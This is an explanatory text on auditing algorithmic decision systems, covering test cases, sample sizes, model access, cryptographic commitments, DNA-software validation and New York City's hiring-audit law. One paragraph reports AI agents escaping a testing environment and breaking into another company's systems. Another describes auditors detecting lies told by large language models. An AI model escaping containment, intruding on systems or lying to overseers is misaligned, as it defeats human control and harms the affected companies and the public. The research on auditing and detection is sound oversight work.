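Tammy Dobbs's lawyers needed a lawsuit before they could question the people behind Arkansas's home-care algorithm. An auditor without a court order may have much less access, sometimes only to the public application form. Auditors can find out different things with each kind of access. For example, the problems with Rosa's heating grant lie in the questions, the weights, the cut-off and the limits on overrides, and no single method would reveal them all.

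### Sending test cases from outside

An auditor who gets no cooperation can still test the agency by sending it pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, much as researchers test landlords for discrimination. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Ian Ayres in which new-car dealers gave women and members of minorities worse prices than white men who used the same bargaining strategy.

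Suppose the auditor sends the heating agency two applications that differ only in a grown-up son's December overtime, and the software accepts one and refuses the other. If the software always gives the same form the same result, this pair proves that the overtime changed the result for that household. It doesn't show why. Kroll and colleagues point out that designers may have written a special rule, that the two cases may fall on opposite sides of an ordinary boundary, or that the software may be very sensitive to small changes. The pair also doesn't show how many real families have the same problem. Similarly, in an experiment with online advertising, changing a user's gender changed the advertisements for high-paid jobs that the user saw, but the researchers could not identify the cause or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

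An agency that checks identities and payslips will reject most invented applications an auditor submits. An organisation that can recognise a test can also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with engine software designed to defeat emissions tests.

### Analysing records of real decisions

Records show how a system treated real people. An auditor could use the heating agency's files to count the families who missed the grant because of seasonal overtime. If the auditor can link the files to other data, they can also examine the target the system was built to predict, as Obermeyer's team did by comparing patients' risk scores with their illnesses.

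The auditor needs enough records to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose an agency accepts 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). A standard formula gives the number of people the auditor needs in each group:

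n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between the groups. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 people in each group.

With only 50 people in each group, the auditor might see 25 acceptances in one and 20 in the other, which is compatible with both no gap and a gap of almost 30 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 50% against 45%, takes nearly 1,600 people in each group. If only one applicant in 20 belongs to the smaller group, the auditor has to go through about 7,800 applications to find 390 people from that group. An organisation that hands over a few hundred files may therefore make a serious gap almost impossible to detect.

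A gap in acceptance rates doesn't prove unfair treatment, because the groups may differ in ways that properly affect the decision. New York City's hiring audits report a ratio of selection rates, which has the same limitation. The records may also lack essential facts. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an agency has no file on someone who gave up halfway through the form. Software logs only what its designers program it to log, and Kroll and colleagues warn that people can rewrite these logs unless the organisation protects them.

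### Reading the code and the documents

An auditor who reads the code of a rules-based system can compare its rules with the law. An auditor of the heating agency's software would find that it adds up every wage earned at an address, and could ask whether the parliament meant that. The code also shows where the treatment of applicants changes, such as at a score of 60, which helps the auditor choose cases to test.

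Even experts miss errors in code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Leading commercial tools designed to find that type of error also missed it. An auditor can find out even less from the source code of a learned model, because the code contains the training method but not the rule, which comes from the data.

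The auditor also has to establish that the organisation uses the code it has shown them. American election authorities have sometimes replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates. Even unchanged code can behave differently if a program it relies on has changed.

Specifications, contracts and test reports can show what the designers intended. But an auditor who only checks the code against the specification will miss mistakes in the specification, as happened with Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations.

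### Testing the model directly

An auditor who can run the software can test thousands of cases without inventing identities. They could rerun last year's heating applications with different weights, or with twelve months of income instead of three, and count how many applicants would gain or lose. If they can also see the code, they can choose more revealing tests.

Auditors can't test every possible input. A form with just 20 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and adding an income figure multiplies that number many times over. However many tests auditors run, the software may behave unexpectedly in a case they didn't try. Some models also keep changing as they process new data, so the results may be out of date before the auditors publish them.

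Auditors often ask to see a model's inner workings, and companies often refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deep into a model each one had access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a proxy for computing power.

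In tests on small models, the number of queries mattered more than the level of access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the simulated auditor was large enough to use the extra data. Seeing the model's inner layers reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a difference between outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it, as in the sample-size calculation.

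Whether auditors could detect cheating depended on their access. In this task, the company sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different case. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many answers they saw. They did better when they could see the model's raw scores and inner layers.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer did slightly better than auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no such access. They did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, so success in one audit may not carry over to another.

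Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should set requirements for access, data and computing power together. A company that wants to keep its model closed could then offer more data instead of more access. This may work well for measuring a gap, but only if the auditor can trust the answers. If the company can substitute false answers, collecting thousands more will make the result look precise even though it is wrong.

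The experimental results may not apply to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were small and used artificial data with only five inputs. The simulated auditors also learned from many examples for which the researchers knew the right answer, and a real auditor may have no such examples.

### Examining how the organisation made its choices

To learn why the heating agency chose a cut-off of 60, an auditor has to read emails, minutes and budgets and interview the people involved, because testing the software wouldn't reveal the reason. The auditor would discover that the agency chose the number to fit its budget and used the vendor's standard weights. The auditor could also ask whether anyone had considered alternatives and what the agency did when caseworkers disagreed with a result.

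The Commonwealth Ombudsman used this method to work out how Australian officials had overlooked the change from "must" to "may". But the method depends on good records and honest witnesses. Most of the American agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted had no record of their model's purpose, and Robodebt officials misled the Ombudsman. Missing records are still a useful finding, because they suggest that the agency can't justify its choice.

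Good records don't prove that a choice was right. The company that used cost to represent patients' needs could have documented sensible reasons for doing so.

### Keeping some cases for people to decide

An auditor with all this access may still not know whether the software makes better decisions than the officials it replaced. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose prospective benchmarking. When an agency introduces a system, it has staff decide a random selection of cases without the software, and compares the results.

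An auditor can measure a system's effect by comparing offices that use it with offices that don't, but only if the offices using it were chosen at random. The US Social Security Administration used software to group similar disability cases so that staff could handle them together. It compared branches that had volunteered to use the software with branches that had refused. The volunteering branches might have had more committed managers, so the agency could not tell how much of any improvement came from the software.

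The heating agency could ask caseworkers to decide 400 randomly chosen applications without seeing the software's scores, and run the same applications through the software. If the caseworkers approved many people with lung disease whom the software refused, the agency would have reason to add a question about health.

Benchmarking can reveal errors and bias, and show how much time a system saves. Comparing officials who use the system with officials who don't can also show whether human reviewers merely follow the software. Repeated comparisons can show that a model has become less accurate because applicants or circumstances have changed. An agency can test a contractor's product this way even if the contractor keeps the code secret. Benchmarking also keeps the agency's staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

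The human decisions can be a poor benchmark if the software has influenced the people who make them. For example, the Social Security Administration's Insight system checks draft decisions for certain errors. Staff who are used to it may stop looking for other errors, and then agree with the system because both miss the same things. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people who had substantial experience before the system was introduced. Staff who fear for their jobs may also work unusually hard to find problems that the software missed, while supporters of the software may decide cases as they expect it would. Reviewing cases in teams makes both less likely.

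Officials may also have been unfair before the software arrived. If they had always treated one group harshly, software that copied them would closely match the benchmark of their past decisions. Sometimes the agency can check the decisions of both officials and software against later facts, such as whether an investigation confirmed a suspected fraud. But no later fact can settle what "cannot afford adequate heating" means, so a disagreement between caseworkers and software would only show the agency which cases to examine.

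Benchmarking denies people in the manual group any benefits of a better system. Engstrom and Ho reply that nobody knows whether a new system is better until someone has tested it. This is convincing when an agency adopts a system, but less so after years of good results. Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases an agency should set aside, how often it should repeat the comparison and who should decide to withdraw a system. They also doubt that agencies will benchmark voluntarily, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures. Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or courts could treat its absence as a reason to reject an agency's decisions.

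### Checking a system that has to stay secret

The simplest way to reconcile secrecy with scrutiny is for the organisation to show its code and records confidentially to an auditor or court, which publishes its conclusions without revealing the secrets. Courts already protect classified information and juvenile records, and they can appoint a technical expert to examine software for them.

The value of confidential access depends on its terms. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

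Even when an auditor has full access, the public has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to trust that the organisation used the program it showed them. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography to reduce the need for this trust.

Before applications open, the heating agency would publish a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from its decision program and a secret key. Nobody can work out the program from the commitment, and the agency can't later pretend it committed to a different program. Kroll and colleagues compare this to putting a document in a sealed envelope.

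When the agency decides Rosa's case, it makes two more commitments, one to her data and one to the result. It then provides a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Rosa can check the proof without seeing the program, and can confirm that other applicants' proofs refer to the same program. If she sues, a court can order the agency to reveal what it committed to. If the agency has destroyed the key needed to do this, the court may assume that the hidden information would have hurt the agency's case.

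Kroll and colleagues apply these methods to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Some applicants suspected that the government fixed the results, and winners risked reprisals from people who took a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. Publishing the software would not have let anyone check a past draw, because the software used new random numbers each time it ran. Publishing the applicants' details would have invaded their privacy. The government could instead commit to the program in advance and derive all the random numbers from one starting value, chosen partly by a public procedure such as rolling dice so that the government could not control it. It could then prove that it had not rerun the lottery to get the winners it wanted.

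These proofs show that an organisation fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, but not that the rule is fair. If the heating agency's rule counts a grown-up son's wages, the proof will confirm that the agency counted such wages for every family. The proof will also be valid with Rosa's misleading income figure, because it doesn't check whether the data is accurate.

An organisation can prove some further properties, for example that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were different. But a similar test for race would not have caught the bias in the hospital software, which didn't use race as an input. Kroll and colleagues also stress that designers need to build these methods into a system from the start, which makes them less useful for the many systems already in use.

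Researchers have since extended the idea to machine-learning models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request specific calculations on the data or model, with proof that the answers are correct. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZkAudit works with some real-world models, including a recommendation model, but most research still concerns proofs of individual results.

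### A secret scoring system for grants

Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for routine use with large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) therefore proposes a design that relies on special hardware. The design is for a public research funder that uses a language model to help score proposals but keeps the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. A human panel makes the final decision.

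The model runs in a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't look into. When the system starts, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, scoring guide and instructions, and signs it. An outside verifier compares this fingerprint with a reference record the funder published when it adopted the policy. For each proposal, the system produces a signed and dated record linking the original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the approved model and scoring guide, and the result.

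If an applicant appeals, an independent board can use this record to check that the approved model scored the right proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The record doesn't show whether the proposal deserved its score. A model that gives higher scores to proposals from famous universities, or a scoring guide that gives extra points for a fashionable style, would pass every check. Bicakci says this explicitly and wants separate audits for bias and quality.

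The design also requires people to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever keeps the reference record. If the funder keeps the record, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers an independent body.

### How DNA software met its standard

An auditor with the software, the data and a written standard can still fail to test what matters. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how American forensic laboratories audit software that interprets DNA from crime scenes. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if they didn't. An analyst must enter some of the information, including an estimate of how many people's DNA the sample contains.

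Laboratories have to test DNA analysis software before they use it in criminal cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues collected five public test reports on a program called STRmix from four laboratories, in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Florida and Maryland. They checked the reports against each of the standard's requirements, interpreting unclear wording generously, and then against the standard's aims. The standard's developers had not stated these aims explicitly, so Jin and colleagues inferred them from its text and an accompanying factsheet. All five reports could count as compliant with the requirements but fell short of the aims.

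Two of the laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate. In real cases, analysts don't know the true number and can easily get it wrong. In one of the New York tests, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. The two laboratories therefore tested the software under easier conditions than those in real cases.

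In all five tests, the laboratories measured accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest to interpret. Under the standard, simple two-person mixtures are also suitable. The laboratories used mixtures in other tests, but no laboratory used the errors it found to specify which kinds of samples the software should not analyse. Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly linked up to 1.3% of other people to a sample. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said beforehand what error rate it would accept.

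The standard allowed this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, but doesn't specify what to measure or what result counts as a failure. It also sets separate requirements for the software's performance and the analyst's input, so a laboratory can comply without testing how the two work together.

These gaps can affect whether a court admits the software's results. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court treated compliance with standards, including those of the body that issued ASB 018, as a reason to admit them. Other federal courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A defendant can't easily make that argument if the laboratory never set a limit.

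The study shows how little a laboratory could do and still plausibly claim to comply with the standard, though an accreditation body might interpret the requirements more strictly. It doesn't show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any criminal case. Jin and colleagues had five of the about 100 reports they estimate should exist. Three of the five were older than the standard, and only Maryland's laboratory claimed to comply with it. A better standard would require laboratories to state the acceptable error rates in advance, test the software together with the analysts who use it, and list the kinds of samples it should not be used for.

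## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial decision software. Unlike the DNA standard, which let laboratories decide what to measure, the law prescribed the measurement for hiring software, but it let each employer decide whether its software needed measuring.

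### Which software the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives the result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

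Suppose two shops buy the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The first shop interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30%, and experience and a recruiter's impression at 35% each. It needs no audit, although a low score can still keep an applicant from getting the job. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

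In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules. Software vendors and hiring platforms complained that the law was too broad. Civil-society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

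The law puts no duties on the vendors, mainly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. An employer therefore has to arrange an audit of software that it usually did not build and may not be able to inspect.

### What the audit has to report

An independent auditor must examine the tool every year and calculate how often it favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is

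(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the software had advanced one fewer woman. The rule is only a rough guide, because an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio and a higher one doesn't rule out discrimination. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of this size could also be due to chance. An auditor needs about 390 people in each group to detect it reliably.

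Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score in the sample. This can hide a large gap, because few employers use the median as their threshold. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio between their rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's, but the ratio in the audit is still 1.

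The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and that they can request another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to test for bias against older or disabled applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

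The law was meant to make hiring software fairer through publicity rather than a required passing score. Job seekers would avoid employers with poor results, and employers would demand fairer software from vendors. This could work only if employers published their audits and job seekers found and understood them.

### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits as a job seeker might, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

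The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It might also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or have read the results and decided to keep them private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

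The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Some employers seemed unsure whether the law covered them. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Others announced that they did not rely "solely" on software, which does not by itself exempt them from the law.

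The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But even though they were trained and knew what to look for, they described the search as difficult and frustrating. An ordinary applicant would probably do worse. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear report would not show how the software compares with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish how fairly their recruiters choose.

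### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. The reports included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

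In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 low ratios out of 386. The two results are hard to compare directly because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and only one is low, at 0.7, the whole audit is included in the first count, but only one of its 20 ratios is counted as low in the second. The two teams also used different collections of reports.

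Employers ought to investigate where the ratios are low, but the low ratios don't establish how many of the tools discriminate, partly because small groups produce erratic ratios and the auditors were often missing information about the applicants.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors must leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had given it. Suppose the earlier example also had 25 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. A reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a serious disadvantage or a slight advantage for women.

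Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. They found that, in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show how many of the reported results are too uncertain to be reassuring, not how many tools are biased.

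The source of the data caused other problems. The city lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, for tools from the vendor HireVue. When there are too few real records, auditors may use "test data", and the law has no rules for creating it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats people.

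Auditors didn't even calculate impact ratios the same way. The rules require them to divide by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. The legally required date on which the employer began using the tool was missing from 86%. Some employers replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

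### How auditors got their data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, and their accounts explain some of these defects. Employers usually hired the auditors, but vendors often held the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive records, and their confidentiality agreements with employers sometimes blocked access altogether. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what was needed for the audit.

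Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible, the same mistake that the study of hospital risk scores had exposed. The city's rules prohibit auditors from guessing the missing details, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because women make up about half of the national population.

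The rules also gave little guidance on which records to include. An auditor told the researchers it would be "very easy" to pick rows of data that gave excellent results. The auditor said they would never do this, but readers of the published summary could not have detected it. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's job was and whether someone who advises a company can also audit it.

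### Twelve phone calls

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had not received many complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also said that the department lacked expertise in artificial intelligence and discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to build that expertise. Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first".

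In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, the department had received two complaints in that time. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 information line 12 times, and only three calls were routed correctly. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

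Twelve calls are a small test, but they make it hard to treat only two complaints as a sign that employers were complying. To complain, a job seeker had to learn that software had scored them, suspect that the employer had no valid audit, and reach the right office. Few people would complete all three steps, and the department would never hear from the rest.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. Still, the difference suggests that the department's staff either missed problems or didn't know what to look for. They had not used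 the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so all of the companies had published something. A company that had ignored the law completely would not have been on the lists.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year, consult the technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about,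 or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm has an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

### Enforcement in 2026

Stricter enforcement became more plausible after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Sam Levine in charge of the department. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The division could provide some of the expertise that Mayuga said the department lacked.

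The department has also warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers or consumers. In October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology. It has shown that it can impose large costs on a company: in September the delivery firm DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of the city's delivery-worker laws. WilmerHale's review of Levine's first ten months, published in November, lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but describes no penalty under it.

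### Why so few employers published

The narrow definition is the best-supported explanation. Nearly all the employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them, and auditors independently described the definition as a huge loophole. But only 26 employers answered, and nobody checked their claims. Some may have had no such software. Others may have relied less on scores to avoid an audit, which would at least have left more of the decision to people.

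Employers also had a legal reason not to publish audit results, since a rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring Local Law 144 would cost at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the maximum fine, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

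But fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained a low ratio. Perhaps some employers published them because their lawyers thought a low ratio for a small group was easy to defend. Nobody knows how the unpublished audits compare.

The legal risk has also changed since those studies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on "disparate impact", meaning a harmful effect on a group whether or not anyone intended it. But New York State wrote disparate impact into its own human rights law in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer in the city may now have less to fear from federal regulators, but a rejected applicant can still sue under state law.

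Weak enforcement made it less risky for employers to stay silent, whatever their reason. An employer with a doubtful argument that its tool was exempt was unlikely to have to defend it. But better enforcement alone would not have produced an audit from the shop that gives its software a weight of 30%, because the law does not require that shop to do one.

To find out how much each explanation matters, the city would have to examine a sample of employers that published nothing and ask what software they use and how they weigh its results. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had that power but rarely used it.

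### The case for a first attempt

One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others. Before 2023, the public had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. The law produced some, and their defects showed later lawmakers fairly precisely what to fix.

The law may also have changed what some employers do. Auditors said clients who had never discussed bias in their software began to write down how it worked and let more of their staff question it. Wright and colleagues think this is the most likely way for the law to do good, because employers have to measure their tools and consider whether they need them. At least one company stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That may not have made its hiring fairer, since nobody measured how its recruiters chose without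 them.

These benefits are real, but the evidence for them comes from a few interviews and one company's reply. No study has shown that the law reduced discrimination in hiring, and this would be hard to show with so few audits and no figures from before the law.

### What researchers would change

The most important proposal, from Wright and colleagues, is to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Employers would then no longer decide whether the law applies to them, and both shops in the earlier example would need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator to publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. Together, these changes would largely end null compliance, because an inspector who found a scoring tool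 in use could look it up, and a missing entry would be a breach.

Groves and colleagues suggest extending the duty to vendors, who hold the data and can change the model. A city would struggle to enforce this, but a state or national government might not. Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to cover more groups, including disabled and older applicants, to measure gaps at the thresholds employers use, and to show how far missing data could change each ratio. They admit some of this would be hard to put into practice.

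Requiring a minimum impact ratio is more contentious. Wright and colleagues suggest one, but concede that any number would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would stop employers from publishing a terrible result and continuing to use the software. But it would also give them a stronger motive to pick favourable data, which the current rules make easy, and a small employer's result could depend on a few candidates. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, and two more women would have closed the gap. Before setting a minimum, a legislature would have to decide which records count and how many an auditor needs.

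Lawmakers could also protect employers from lawsuits based on the audits they publish. More employers would probably publish, but rejected applicants would lose one of the few ways they can use an audit. Requiring companies to submit every audit to the regulator would address the same problem with less harm to applicants, if the regulator checked which companies had failed to submit one.

According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), since January 2026 an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect, or fails to tell employees that it is using AI. Unlike New York City's law, this law regulates the outcome. But it requires notice rather than a published audit, so a rejected applicant may know that the employer used software and still have no figures to show that it treated people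 like them worse.

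## What keeps an auditor independent?

New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring software, but employers usually choose and pay the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Private auditors in many other fields work on the same terms. An auditor may lose a client by upsetting it and may attract more clients by being known as lenient.

### How a client shapes an audit

Suppose the agency that refused Rosa a heating grant hires an auditor to check whether its software applies the agency's rules correctly. It does, so the auditor never has to examine the rules themselves. The auditor still notices that many families miss the grant because of temporary overtime, and writes in a draft that the software "wrongly refuses" them. The agency asks for changes, and in the final report the auditor suggests that the agency "could consider refining its measure of income". A confidentiality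 clause then allows the agency to publish only a summary, so the public learns almost nothing about the problem, even though the auditor hasn't lied.

HireVue and pymetrics, which sell software for screening job applicants, both paid for audits that drew criticism over their independence. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and how the results reached the public. The auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, reviewed documents about one of HireVue's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

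The researchers who audited pymetrics had better access. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that these researchers examined the code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their full method and results. But pymetrics funded the study and helped frame its questions, and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. Many academics signed an open letter objecting that the company had marketed the study as a "third-party audit". Publishing the method at least let other people judge the work, whereas HireVue's confidentiality agreement made its audit difficult to judge.

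An auditor may also hope to sell the client other services. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and many people think this contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

### The experiment with pollution auditors

The best direct evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an audit firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

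*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

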